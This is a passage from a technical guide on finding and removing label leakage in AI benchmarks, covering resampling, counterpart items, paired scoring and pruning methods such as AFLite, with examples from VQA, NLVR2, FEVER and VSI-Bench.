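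*AGQA* (2021) applied a similar procedure to questions about videos, but with much narrower groups. For example, one group contains only questions about whether someone takes both a dish and a picture. For yes/no questions, *AGQA* equalized the number of "yes" and "no" answers in the broad groups first, then in the narrow ones. The broad step is unnecessary for these questions because evenly split narrow groups add up to an evenly split total. The broad step can also discard items that the narrow step would have kept.

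This balancing cut 192 million question-answer pairs to 3.9 million, but some cues remained. *AGQA 2.0* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala, 2022) used a stricter procedure that kept 2.27 million of 96.85 million pairs. After that, no text-only model scored above 51% on questions with two possible answers. Resampling can therefore remove almost all of the leakage, but here it discarded about 98% of the items. That loss is acceptable when a program generates questions for almost nothing, but not when people are paid to write each one.

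### Matching word frequencies in VALSE

Freely written sentences rarely repeat, so exact matching would discard almost all of them. *VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) matches words instead. The benchmark pairs a photograph's correct caption with a foil, a copy made false by changing one word or phrase, and a model has to tell the two apart.

For spatial relations, the foils replace one preposition with another. Whenever a foil changed "on" to "underneath", Parcalabescu and colleagues looked for another that changed "underneath" to "on", so that both words would be about equally common in captions and foils. For singular and plural, a foil that contradicts "some flowers" has to say "exactly one flower", since "a flower" would still be true. But if only foils contained "exactly one", the phrase would reveal which sentences were foils. Parcalabescu and colleagues therefore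 added such phrases to the correct captions as well, and made foils that changed singular to plural as well as plural to singular.

They then gave two text-only language models, GPT-1 and GPT-2, each caption with its foil and counted how often each model gave the caption the higher probability. The table shows some of these results, in per cent, alongside the best of five models that also saw the photographs. Guessing gives 50%.

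| Part of the benchmark | GPT-1 | GPT-2 | Best with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural | 53.1 | 51.9 | 72.4 |
| Counting, balanced version | 51.2 | 51.6 | 76.7 |
| Spatial relations | 77.2 | 75.0 | 67.7 |
| Swapped participants | 72.2 | 76.9 | 68.6 |

The text-only models did little better than guessing in the first two parts, but they beat every model with visual input in the other two. The swapped participants are the clearest case, because caption and foil contain exactly the same words, as in "a man shouts at a woman" and "a woman shouts at a man". Their word frequencies therefore match perfectly, but word order still reveals the foil when the swap has a ball throwing a tennis player.

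Balancing prepositions has the same weakness. Suppose the builder has two correct captions, "the cat is on the sofa" and "the shoes are under the bed", and makes a foil of each by swapping "on" and "under". Each preposition now occurs once in a caption and once in a foil, but most people could still pick the correct captions without seeing a photograph. To balance the whole phrases, the builder would need photographs of cats under sofas and shoes on beds.

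Word matching is still a sensible first step for freely written sentences, but the builder has to follow it with a blind test that can use word order. The scores above probably overstate the problem for a true-or-false benchmark, since choosing the likelier of two nearly identical sentences is easier than judging one alone. On the other hand, GPT-1 and GPT-2 were already old when VALSE appeared, and current models are far better at recognizing plausible sentences.

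The "adversarial" version of VALSE's counting test has a complete leak by design. Every correct caption has a number of four or more, and every foil has a number from zero to three. Parcalabescu and colleagues wanted to penalise models that prefer small numbers because small numbers are more common in their training data. But a model that always picks the larger number would score 100%. The test is informative only for models that have had no chance to learn this rule, and only alongside the balanced version.

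### Spreading manipulated turns over a dialogue

In a dialogue benchmark, the position of the manipulated turn can also reveal the label. The builder usually doesn't have to discard examples to prevent this, because they decide where the falsehoods go and can spread them evenly across positions from the start.

*FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models correct a user who misdescribes a photograph, for example by calling a train a bus. Its 1,080 photographs are balanced across three levels of visual complexity, four kinds of object and three kinds of error (in identity, attribute or location), with 30 photographs for each combination. The ten questions about each photograph are not balanced, however. All ten are about the same object, but the first three describe it correctly and the other seven all contain the same error.

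A guesser can therefore answer all 10,800 questions correctly from the turn number alone, by assuming that the description is correct up to turn 3 and false from turn 4. The wording of the dialogue is a second cue, because a model that has read "train" three times and then reads "bus" can object without looking at the photograph.

The published scores don't suggest that the models had learned the schedule. Ma and colleagues didn't train any model on the dialogues, and on average the models corrected about 56% of the errors in identity, 41% in attributes and 15% in location. A model that had learned to object from turn 4 onwards would have come much closer to 100%. But a model can detect the change from "train" to "bus" without any training. Running the dialogues without the photographs would show how many corrections depend on that change. A future model trained on similar dialogues could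 also easily learn the schedule.

The fixed order also weakens two of the benchmark's findings. Ma and colleagues report that the models wrongly corrected only about 1% of the accurate descriptions, which suggests that the models don't object indiscriminately. But all the accurate descriptions come before the first error, so a model that began to object at turn 4 and never stopped would pass this check. They also report that ten of the 20 models corrected the error less often at turn 10 than at turn 4, by between 5 and 16 percentage points. Since the error always starts at turn 4, the data can't show whether the models got used to it or get worse in longer dialogues.

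Starting the error at a random turn would not stop the turn number from helping to predict the answer. Suppose the error is equally likely to begin at any of the ten turns or not at all, and persists once it begins. Then 1 in 11 questions is false at turn 1 and 10 in 11 are false at turn 10, and guessing from the turn number alone would be 72.7% accurate.

A mirrored schedule solves this. For every dialogue that switches from the correct description to the false one, the builder adds one that switches from false to correct at the same turn, which doubles the number of dialogues needed. Exactly half of the questions at each turn are then false. A model that reads "train" and later "bus" can still detect the change, but it can't tell from the change alone which word fits the photograph. If the switch comes at different turns in different dialogues, the builder can also distinguish the effect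 of repetition from that of length.

Cues in the descriptions themselves would remain. For example, "the bus on the tracks" sounds wrong even without seeing the photograph. Some false locations also make the description longer, as when "gray road bicycle" became "gray road bicycle on the right".

### The case for balancing every word

Researchers disagree about how far balancing should go. Gardner and colleagues want every single feature to be uninformative about the label, and they have an argument for why ordinary data collection won't achieve this. Imagine a writer who thinks of film reviews in which "amazing" is equally common in favourable and unfavourable ones. Whenever the writer thinks of an unfavourable review with that word, there is a probability r that they reject it and think of another. For each favourable review with "amazing", only 1 − r unfavourable ones survive, so

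P(favourable | "amazing") = 1 / (1 + 1 − r) = 1 / (2 − r)

This is 0.56 when r = 0.2 and 0.91 when r = 0.9. Collecting more reviews doesn't help, because the formula doesn't depend on how many there are. Adding more writers helps only to the extent that their habits differ, and instructions or common usage often give them similar habits.

A larger dataset does make the bias easier to detect. For a word that occurs n times in a benchmark with two labels, and whose more common label makes up a share p of those occurrences, Gardner and colleagues calculate

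z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

The larger z is, the less likely the imbalance arose by chance. The threshold for z is strict, to allow for the number of words tested, and is about 5 for the 28,000 words in SNLI. With the slight bias from r = 0.2, the word's z would reach this threshold after about 2,000 occurrences.

For the four words in the invented example above, this statistic is 10.4 for "not", 4.0 for "never", 1.4 for "unicycle" and 1.0 for "the", so the very common but nearly balanced "the" no longer outranks "never" as it did under local mutual information. In a very large benchmark, however, even tiny imbalances produce a high z. The builder should use z to decide which cues are real, and use the accuracy a guesser gains from them to decide which to repair first.

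Weak cues can still affect models. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z with the 50 with the lowest. The high-z words raised the model's confidence in that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the low-z words did. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

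### The case against

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing individual words is too little, and that taking balancing further can be too much. Pairs of words can predict the label even when each individual word is balanced, as the statements about zebras and toasters showed. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that a model that has memorised "very good" as favourable may then misjudge "not very good". Pairs would therefore need balancing too, followed by longer combinations.

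Later work supports this half of the argument. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried to balance thousands of words at once. They weighted the items, rather than dropping any, to make the labels for every word as even as possible. This worked for three of four training sets, but in all three the labels for pairs of neighbouring words became less even. In SNLI, the average deviation fell from 0.057 to 0.040 for single words and rose from 0.059 to 0.122 for a random sample of pairs.

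In SNLI's training data, 2,368 items containing the word "nobody" are labeled "contradiction", and only 13 have one of the other two labels. To give the three labels equal weight, each of those 13 items would have to count about 364 times as much as a "contradiction" item. Any phrase that happens to occur in the 13 items would then become a strong cue. A builder who weights or resamples by single words should therefore count the pairs again afterwards.

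Builders can balance word pairs across labels if they know which pairs to look for. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) did this with a set of items written by a language model. In the original data, "nobody is" had the label "contradiction" 100% of the time and "is sleeping" had it 86% of the time. In the new set, each had that label exactly half the time. This method doesn't address longer or unlisted combinations.

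Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that a dataset in which every combination of features is balanced contains nothing to learn. Their example is a function of two binary digits whose value is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. Neither digit alone predicts the value, but the pair determines it. Balancing the pairs as well would mean adding each pair again with the opposite value, so the pair would no longer predict the value either. They leave open whether there is a level of balancing between too little and too much.

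For statements with a supplied context, there is one. A complete set of items about zebras has the same structure as their function:

| Statement | Photograph | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "there is a zebra" | with a zebra | true |
| "there is a zebra" | without a zebra | false |
| "there is no zebra" | with a zebra | false |
| "there is no zebra" | without a zebra | true |

Neither the statement nor the photograph predicts the label alone, whatever combination of the statement's words a guesser uses, but together they determine it. The builder should balance every combination of words within the statement but leave alone the combinations that join the statement to its context, because the test measures those. Exact matching does this. The objection still applies to film reviews and to claims about the world presented without evidence, because the text is the only input.

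Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that balancing is undesirable even where it is possible. When people lack information, they rely on what is usually true, for instance that someone who receives a gift is happy, and a model trained on perfectly balanced data wouldn't learn this. Their argument is mainly about training sets, and they grant that balancing removes some harmful cues. Balancing a test set doesn't take knowledge away from a model. Hudson and Manning say that an educated guess is legitimate when there is no other information, but that a test should be hard to pass by guessing. A balanced test may be unfair where the context is unclear, as in a blurred photograph, so the builder should remove items that people can't settle either.

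They advise building large test sets so that differences between models are statistically reliable. This is harder to reconcile with resampling, which makes test sets smaller.

### Which features deserve the effort

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied to Gardner and colleagues that there are different kinds of correlation between words and labels. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with favourable reviews, but "pizza" does so only because these reviewers like pizza. Replacing "pizza" with "film" usually leaves the label unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation for "pizza" will probably fail with other reviewers, but the one for "amazing" will hold almost everywhere.

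He also worked out that each part of such a sentence would be uninformative by itself only if the food were unrelated to the verdict and exactly half of the favourable and half of the unfavourable sentences contained a negation. Natural text doesn't meet these conditions, so nearly every word will be correlated with the label to some extent. Eisenstein concludes that identifying which correlations are a threat requires knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) draws a similar distinction between features that are irrelevant to the label and those that affect it without determining it, such as "not", and describes the second kind as more common.

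In a true-or-false benchmark, a word that predicts the label raises a blind guesser's score whether or not it affects the statement's truth, so both kinds of word need balancing. If the word has no bearing on the label, such as a speaker's name in a dialogue, the builder can replace it at random in every item without losing anything. Adding or removing "not" reverses the label, so the builder has to keep the word and include equal numbers of true and false statements that contain it.

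## Rebalancing by adding counterparts with the opposite answer

Exact matching removed "the dog is not black" from the earlier example because all 120 of its items were false. To keep such a statement, the builder has to add counterparts, which are items with the same statement or cues but the opposite answer. Here, that means finding 120 contexts with a dog that isn't black.

The best blind accuracy predicts how much work this takes. In each group of identical statements, the builder has to bring the rarer label up to the number of the more common one. Over the whole benchmark this adds up to

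new items needed = (2 × best blind accuracy − 1) × existing items

The example has 9,060 items and a best blind accuracy of 66.4%, so it needs 2,980 new items. If people wrote the statements freely and each occurs only once, the formula gives 100%, so the benchmark has to double in size.

### Editing a scene until the answer changes

Zhang and colleagues balanced the yes/no questions about VQA's clip-art scenes, which people had built from a library of human figures, animals and objects. They showed workers a scene with its question and had them edit the scene until the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could move the sun into open sky.

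The workers had to change the scene as little as possible, keep it realistic, and keep the question sensible. To make "no" the right answer to "is the woman sitting on a couch?", a worker could make the woman stand up but could not delete her.

Of 17,760 scenes, the workers marked 2,137 as impossible to change, usually because the library lacked what they needed. For instance, it has no rain, so they couldn't change the answer to "Is it raining?" to "yes". They made counterparts for the remaining scenes, 10,295 for training and 5,328 for testing.

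A blind classifier trained on the original questions scored 78.9% on the original test set and 66.0% on the balanced one. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on balanced data, it scored 63.3% on the balanced test set, slightly less than always answering "no" (63.9%). Chance is above 50% here because VQA's scoring is lenient.

Even so, 20.48% of the balanced test set had no counterpart, compared with 92.65% of the original set. Only 5.93% lacked one because nobody could change the scene. For the other 14.55%, an editor changed the scene, but the most common answer among ten people was not the one the editor had intended.

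If a share u of the items has no counterpart, a guesser that knew the labels of all those items would score 0.5 + u/2, or about 60% for this test set under ordinary scoring. A real guesser would do worse, but some of the unpaired items are especially easy to guess. For example, "Is it raining?" has no counterpart because its answer is always "no".

### Choosing a similar photograph

Goyal and colleagues ruled out such detailed editing for photographs, so for VQA v2 they had workers choose a different photograph. A neural network found the 24 photographs most similar to the original. A worker then picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer, and ten other people answered the question for the new photograph. This produced about 1.1 million question-photograph pairs, nearly twice as many as before.

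For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable photograph among the 24. Sometimes the question was about a small object that the similar photographs lacked. In other cases the required answer was rare, as with a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9% of the questions, the new photograph turned out to have the same answer as the old one.

*On the Flip Side* (Grand, Szanto and colleagues, 2018) found that the photograph chosen as a counterpart was among the five most similar to the original 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a random choice. Close matches make good counterparts because a model has to detect a detail to tell them apart from the original.

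Answers to each type of question became much more varied, but some bias remained. On the yes/no questions of VQA v2, a blind model scored 67.0%, compared with 61.2% for always answering "yes". The unpaired questions are a likely reason.

MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, scored 81.2% on the original yes/no questions but 70.4% on the balanced ones. The missing cues may not explain the whole drop, because the similar photographs may also have made the test harder. When Goyal and colleagues trained MCB on a balanced set of the same size as the original, its score on the balanced questions rose to 74.9%, so at least part of the drop came from what the model had learned from unbalanced data.

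### Writing each sentence for both labels

Planning for both labels before anyone writes a statement takes less work than adding counterparts afterward. Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018) did this for NLVR2, described in *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*, where the context is a pair of photographs. Each worker saw four pairs with similar content and wrote one sentence that was true of two pairs and false of the other two. For example, one worker wrote that the left photograph had more birds than the right one.

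Every sentence thus produced four items. Workers then judged each item separately, and Suhr and colleagues removed the 8.5% where this judgement differed from the writer's. This left 107,292 items from 29,680 sentences, at an average cost of $0.65 per sentence, or $0.18 per item.

A text-only classifier scored 51.1% on the public test set, the same as always answering "true". Both scores are 1.1 points above 50% because the checks removed slightly more false items than true ones.

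This method balances the sentences but not the photographs. Workers chose which pairs of photographs their sentence would be true of. In *NLVR2 Visual Bias Analysis*, Suhr and Artzi (2019) checked whether some pairs were more likely to be chosen. In the training data, 33,866 pairs appear with two sentences each. If the labels were independent, half of these pairs would have the same label both times, but 62.8% did. Workers probably found it easier to write a true sentence about the two pairs that looked most alike.

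Suhr and Artzi calculate that a guesser using only the photographs could score 83.5% in the worst case. That figure exaggerates the danger, because it counts every pair that occurs only once as a correct guess. A classifier that Suhr and colleagues had trained on the photographs alone scored 51.9% on the public test set. Suhr and Artzi also checked two leading models on the development items whose photographs occur once with each label. The models lost only 0.9 and 1.4 points on this subset, so they had made little use of the cue.

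A builder can balance the answers across both contexts and statements by pairing each of two contexts with each of two statements. *NaturalBench* (2024) groups two photographs with two questions so that switching only the photograph or only the question changes the answer. To reduce the human work, *NaturalBench* searched for pairs of photographs whose captions existing models mixed up, and had ChatGPT write questions that told the two captions apart. Two people then checked every item. Without the photographs, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance, even after training on half of the benchmark's questions and answers.

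### Crossing claims with evidence

The same design works when the context is text. In FEVER, a model must decide whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) trained BERT on the claims alone. It scored 61.7%, compared with 33.3% for always giving the most common label.

Ranking the two-word phrases in FEVER's claims by local mutual information showed that most of the strongest cues for refuted claims were negations. In the training set, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims, compared with 90% in the development set. For "failed to", the figures were 88% and 96%. FEVER's annotators had made false claims by altering existing ones, often by adding a negation.

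Knowledge of the world could also have helped the classifier. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler classifier twice. It scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large collection of text and 54.1% with random ones. Since random representations contain no knowledge, most of the advantage over 33.3% must come from patterns in the claims.

To build a test without these cues, Schuster and colleagues took a claim with its evidence and wrote a second claim and second evidence. The new pair has the same label as the original, but each new sentence has the opposite relation to the original sentence it meets. An invented example shows how this produces four items:

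| Claim | Evidence | Label | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge did not open before 1900." | "The bridge opened in 1887." | refuted | original pair |
| "The bridge opened before 1900." | "The bridge opened in 1912." | refuted | written pair |
| "The bridge did not open before 1900." | "The bridge opened in 1912." | supported | crossed |
| "The bridge opened before 1900." | "The bridge opened in 1887." | supported | crossed |

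Each claim occurs once with each label, so every phrase in it is split evenly between the labels. "Did not" is in one refuted item and one supported item, so p(refuted | "did not") = 0.5. "Before 1900" is in both claims, so it occurs twice with each label. Any combination of words within a claim is also split evenly, as is every phrase in the evidence.

The method takes fairly little writing, since every two sentences written add three items. Schuster and colleagues expanded 239 original pairs into 956 items, leaving out FEVER's third label. Two people checked 285 of the items and agreed with the label for 94% of them.

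They then tested three models trained on FEVER. The last two columns show the results after a change to the training, described below. All figures are accuracy in per cent on supported and refuted claims:

| Model | FEVER | New items | FEVER, reweighted | New items, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8 | 58.7 | – | – |
| ESIM | 80.8 | 55.9 | 76.0 | 59.3 |
| BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 | 84.6 | 61.6 |

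Scores just above 50% probably make the models look more dependent on cues than they were, because the figures leave out the original pairs. A guesser that uses only the claim and is right about the original pair must be wrong when the same claim is paired with the new evidence. It gets one of the two items with the new claim right, so it scores 33% on the three added items, not 50%. If the figures in the table cover all three, the models must have used the evidence for a good number of items. Including all four items in the score avoids this problem.

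The models may also have made errors because the new evidence contradicted facts they learned in training. In one item, the evidence describes the English actor Tim Roth as American, but BERT was trained on Wikipedia and may have learned that he is English. A model that relies on those facts over the evidence gets such an item wrong without using any cue in the wording. Claims about invented subjects avoid this problem.

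### Reweighting the training data

Schuster and colleagues considered it too expensive to write counterparts for FEVER's whole training set, so they gave the existing items different weights. Item i has the weight 1 + αᵢ, where αᵢ is never negative. For a phrase w and a label c, the weighted share of the phrase's items with that label is

b(w, c) = [ sum of (1 + αᵢ) over items with w and label c ] / [ sum of (1 + αᵢ) over items with w ]

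A program then looks for the weights that minimise

Σ_w max_c b(w, c) + λ‖α‖

The first term is smallest when every phrase is equally common with all labels. The second term grows with the extra weights, and the constant λ sets its influence. During training, each item's error is multiplied by 1 + αᵢ.

Suppose "did not" occurs in 100 claims, of which 83 are refuted. To reduce the refuted share to a third, the other 17 claims need a combined weight of 166, or almost ten each. In the actual data, the weights reduced the refuted share for "did not" from 0.83 to 0.35.

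Reweighting raised accuracy on the new items by 3.4 points for ESIM and 3.3 for BERT, but lowered accuracy on FEVER's own items by 4.8 and 1.6 points. Some of that loss is harmless, because FEVER's development set contains the same cues and a model that stops using them will score lower there. But the gain on the new items is small, and models trained this way still scored far lower on them than on FEVER.

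### Mirroring the cues in an argument task

Niven and Kao found a way to add counterparts that takes hardly any writing. In their task, a model sees a claim and a reason and must choose which of two statements connects them. One item has the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason "People can choose not to use Google". The right statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

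The task's creators wrote every wrong statement to support the opposite claim, so Niven and Kao could negate the claim and swap the right and wrong answers. For example, if the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, the right connecting statement is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each statement is then right once and wrong once, so words such as "not" no longer help on their own. Most of the negated claims for validation and testing already existed elsewhere in the data, and a native speaker wrote the rest.

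BERT's best run scored 77% on the original test set, three points below people without training in the task. On the mirrored test set, its best run scored 53% and its average was 50%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. The result supports this conclusion for BERT as they trained it, on items full of cues.

They also report that BERT did beat chance when its training included negated items, and attribute this to cues that link the claim to the statements. In the Google example, a model could use negation as such a cue. If it chooses the statement with a negation when the claim has one, and the other statement when it doesn't, it gets both versions right without understanding either. Mirroring balances each statement by itself, but a negated claim can give a model a new pattern to match.

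### Giving credit only for complete pairs

Counterparts allow a stricter score. A model that ignores the context gives both items of a pair the same answer, so it gets 50% under ordinary scoring. It gets zero under paired scoring, which gives credit only when both answers are right. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) gives a short proof of the zero score for questions about images, assuming that the two items differ only in the image, that no answer counts as right for both, and that the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

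Without the last condition, a blind model can get some pairs right by luck. If it answers "true" with probability q, independently each time, it gets both items right with probability

q × (1 − q)

The chance of guessing both items in an opposite-answer pair correctly is highest for a fair coin, at 25%. With two statements and two contexts, a fair coin gets all four items right in 1 of 16 cases, or about 6%.

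A model can beat random guessing on single items and still score below 25%, the score expected from guessing, on pairs. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of videos that show the same things but differ in how events unfold, for example in speed or order. Keye-VL-1.5 was right on 55.6% of single items, but it answered a question correctly for both videos only 17.5% of the time. It often gave the same answer for both videos, which gets half the points when items are scored separately and none when both answers must be right. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2% on single items, 60.2% on question pairs and 48.2% on complete groups of four.

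Paired scoring works only if the pairs are complete. Suhr and colleagues gave a model credit for a sentence in NLVR2 when it was right about all the sentence's photographs. Always answering "true" still earned credit for 4.2% of the sentences in the public test set, because the checks had removed all their false items. Zhang and colleagues removed incomplete pairs first, and their blind classifier scored zero. Their best model, which used the scenes, got 34.7% of the pairs right.

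*TwinPast* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference between the two scores can be. The benchmark tests whether models use earlier events in a video. Each of its 350 pairs has two videos with different earlier events but the same ending. Both videos come with the same question and answer options, but the right answer differs.

| Who answered, and from what | Single answers right | Both answers right |
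|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, question only | 42.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, last four frames | 42.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, up to 64 frames | 60.0% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, whole video | 95.1% | 91.4% |
| People who could replay the video | 93.4% | 88.3% |

Uniform guessing gets 17.8% of these pairs right, which is below 25% because some questions have more than two options. Without the video, the Qwen model gets none right because its answers don't vary, and DeepSeek-Flash gets 2.1% right because it sometimes answers the same question differently on a second attempt.

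Yang and colleagues correct for this by also counting the pairs in which each video receives the other's right answer. If a model's answers vary for reasons unrelated to the video, it is equally likely to give answers A and B in the right order or the reverse. Subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones removes the score expected from luck. The result for DeepSeek-Flash was −0.3 points when blind and 39.1 points with up to 64 frames.

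### Faulty counterparts and new cues

Paired scoring increases the effect of labelling errors. If 5% of the labels are wrong, independently of one another, a perfect model scores 95% on single items but only about 90% on pairs, since 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. The builder therefore has to check the counterparts at least as carefully as the originals. For TimeBlind, two people reviewed each group of two videos and two questions, and both had to approve every item. The review took 62 hours for 600 groups, or roughly six minutes per group.

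Even with correct labels, the added half can contain a cue of its own. Suppose a blind guesser answers 80% of the original items correctly, and edited scenes look slightly different from original ones. A model that detects this difference can give the answer the wording suggests for each original and the opposite answer for its edited counterpart. It then answers 80% of all items correctly, and both items in 80% of the pairs, without checking what the question is about. A blind test would not detect this cue, because each question has both answers equally often.

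VQA v2 and NLVR2 are less exposed to this problem because the photographs for both labels come from the same collection. Crossing also helps, since original and new sentences each appear equally often with both labels. But in the FEVER set, a model that could distinguish new sentences from original ones could answer "refuted" whenever claim and evidence have the same origin and "supported" otherwise. This rule would score 58.6%, because 140 of the 239 original pairs were refuted. Starting with equal numbers of supported and refuted pairs would have reduced its score to 50%.

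The builder can check for such cues by training a classifier to tell original contexts from added ones without seeing the statements. If the classifier succeeds, the safest repair is to put both sets of contexts through the same process, for example by having one writer reword the original evidence as well.

Yang and colleagues ran another check on 175 of their pairs. They covered the parts of the earlier frames that determine the answer and, in a separate test, equally large areas elsewhere. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash got 82.9% of pairs right with nothing covered, 12.0% with the decisive parts covered, and 81.7% with the other areas covered. If the model had relied on some accidental difference between the two videos, covering the decisive parts would have lowered its score far less.

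## Removing items that a text-only classifier can predict

Resampling works only for cues that a builder can name, and adding counterparts requires new writing or new contexts. When the cues are unknown or too numerous to list, a builder can train a text-only classifier to find them, then remove the items whose labels it predicts most reliably. This method, called pruning, requires no knowledge of how the cues arose, and the remaining items keep their human-checked labels.

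### Why removal has to be gradual

Most pruning methods repeat the same loop:

1. Split the items at random, train a blind classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other. Repeat with new splits until every item has several predictions.
2. Score each item by the share of its predictions that are right.
3. Remove a small batch of the items with the highest scores.
4. Start again with the remaining items. Stop when no score exceeds a chosen threshold, or when the benchmark has shrunk to a chosen size.

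An invented benchmark of 200 statements shows why step 4 is necessary. Most statements with "not" are false and most of the others are true:

| | At the start | After one large removal | After many small removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "not" | 20 true, 80 false | 20 true, 0 false | 20 true, 20 false |
| Without "not" | 80 true, 20 false | 0 true, 20 false | 20 true, 20 false |
| Best blind accuracy | 80% | 100% | 50% |

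The first classifier learns to answer "false" when a statement contains "not" and "true" otherwise, which is right for 160 statements. If the builder removes all 160 at once, only the exceptions remain, and "not" becomes a perfect sign of a true statement. If the builder removes small batches instead, each new classifier makes less confident predictions, and the loop stops when true and false statements are about equally common both with and without "not". This leaves 80 statements, as many as exact matching would have kept, but the builder doesn't need to know that "not" was the cue.

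Step 1 requires several predictions because a single prediction can be right by luck. A classifier that has learned nothing gets half the true-or-false items right, and removing those items would shrink a sound benchmark by half.

### AFLite and SugarCrepe

*WinoGrande* (2019), a large set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, introduced AFLite, the best-known version of this loop. AFLite uses a language model to turn each item into a list of numbers, then trains many simple classifiers on those numbers. The language model processes each item only once, so the later rounds take little compute.

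Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) tested AFLite more thoroughly in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. They first planted a cue in 75% of the items in an artificial dataset, which let a simple classifier solve a task that was otherwise too complex for it. After AFLite removed many of those items, the task was hard for the simple classifier again, but a more complex one could still solve it.

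"Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases" applied AFLite to SNLI, which lowered model accuracy from 92% to 62%. That drop doesn't measure label leakage, because AFLite's classifiers were given both sentences of each pair. AFLite could remove an item because its wording gave away the label or because the two sentences were easy to compare. For a true-or-false benchmark, the classifier should be given only the statement, so that a high score always indicates leakage.

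A test on misleading sentence pairs gives better evidence that AFLite removed shortcuts from SNLI. Le Bras and colleagues trained one model on the filtered third of the data and another on a random third, then tested both on three kinds of pairs in which the sentences share many words but the second doesn't follow from the first. The model trained on the filtered third scored 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5% on the three kinds, compared with 56.6%, 19.6% and 13.8% for the model trained on the random third. It also scored higher than a model trained on the full dataset.

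*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark in which a model must choose between a photograph's correct caption and an incorrect one, called a foil. Older benchmarks of this kind used rules to generate foils such as "The grass is eating the horse." Two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that rates grammar, beat 17 vision-language models on nine of ten tasks. For *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write more natural foils, checked them by hand and then used the same two text-only models to prune the benchmark.

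For each pair, the procedure subtracts the foil's plausibility and grammar scores from the caption's, and the two gaps place the pair in a cell of a grid. The opposite cell holds pairs with the same gaps in the other direction. If 90 captions are slightly more plausible and grammatical than their foils, and 30 foils are more plausible and grammatical than their captions by the same amounts, the procedure keeps 30 pairs of each kind. A rule that uses only these two scores can then do no better than chance, apart from small differences within a cell. The finished benchmark has 7,512 pairs.

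Pruning, like exact matching, can't balance a cue that occurs with only one label. Hsieh and colleagues left out foils made by adding "no" or "not" because anyone could recognise them by that word.

### Pruning VSI-Bench

The Test-set Stress-Test showed that a text-only model could learn many of the answers in VSI-Bench, the set of template-generated questions about videos. Brown and colleagues therefore wrote a separate filter for each type of question, and together the filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54.0%). One filter is based on how close an object's size is to the average for its kind.

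They measured the effect on LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model they had trained on questions from the same templates. Its score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the videos and from 57.1 to 48.7 with them. Both scores had to fall somewhat, because questions that a model can guess without the video are also easy for it with the video. But the gap between them grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, so success on the remaining questions depends more on the videos.

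To check that this didn't come from having fewer questions, they removed 54% of the questions at random in ten separate runs. They also tried an automated method, Iterative Bias Pruning, which repeatedly removes the questions that a classifier based on hand-chosen features predicts best.

| How they chose the questions to remove | Removed | Score with videos minus score without |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0% | 12.4 |
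| At random | 54.0% | 12.4 |
| Loop, with multiple-choice and numerical questions ranked separately | 19.5% | 12.4 |
| Loop, same share of each question type | 54.0% | 14.1 |
| Loop, same number of each type as the filters | 54.0% | 14.5–14.7 |
| Hand-written filters | 54.0% | 16.7 |

The filters also changed the mix of questions. They removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. This change can't explain the whole improvement, because the loop that removed the same share of each type left the mix unchanged and still beat random removal. It also doesn't explain why the filters beat the loop, since they stayed about two points ahead when the loop removed as many questions of each type as they did. The hand-written filters probably captured the cues better than the classifier did.

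The difference also widened for Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning, from 19.2 to 26.0 points. For five other models, the change was between −0.5 and +2.2 points. Those five had the lowest blind scores before filtering, so they had probably made little use of the cues that the filters removed.

Pruning did not remove all the leakage. Training LLaVA-Video-7B on similar questions raised its score on the filtered set by 17.4 points with the videos and by 11.7 without them, so two thirds of the gain still required no video. The filters may also have introduced new cues. For example, if they remove mostly objects of typical size, a model can learn to avoid answers near the average size. Brown and colleagues did not repeat their audit on the filtered set, but they advise doing so before releasing any refined version.

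They also tried pruning MMMU, where blind scores come mostly from knowledge of college subjects. Removing 100 questions raised one model's difference from 6.7 to 7.5 points. That is well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 from 1,000 random removals, so the increase is not evidence that the pruning worked.

### Balancing captions with three text-only models

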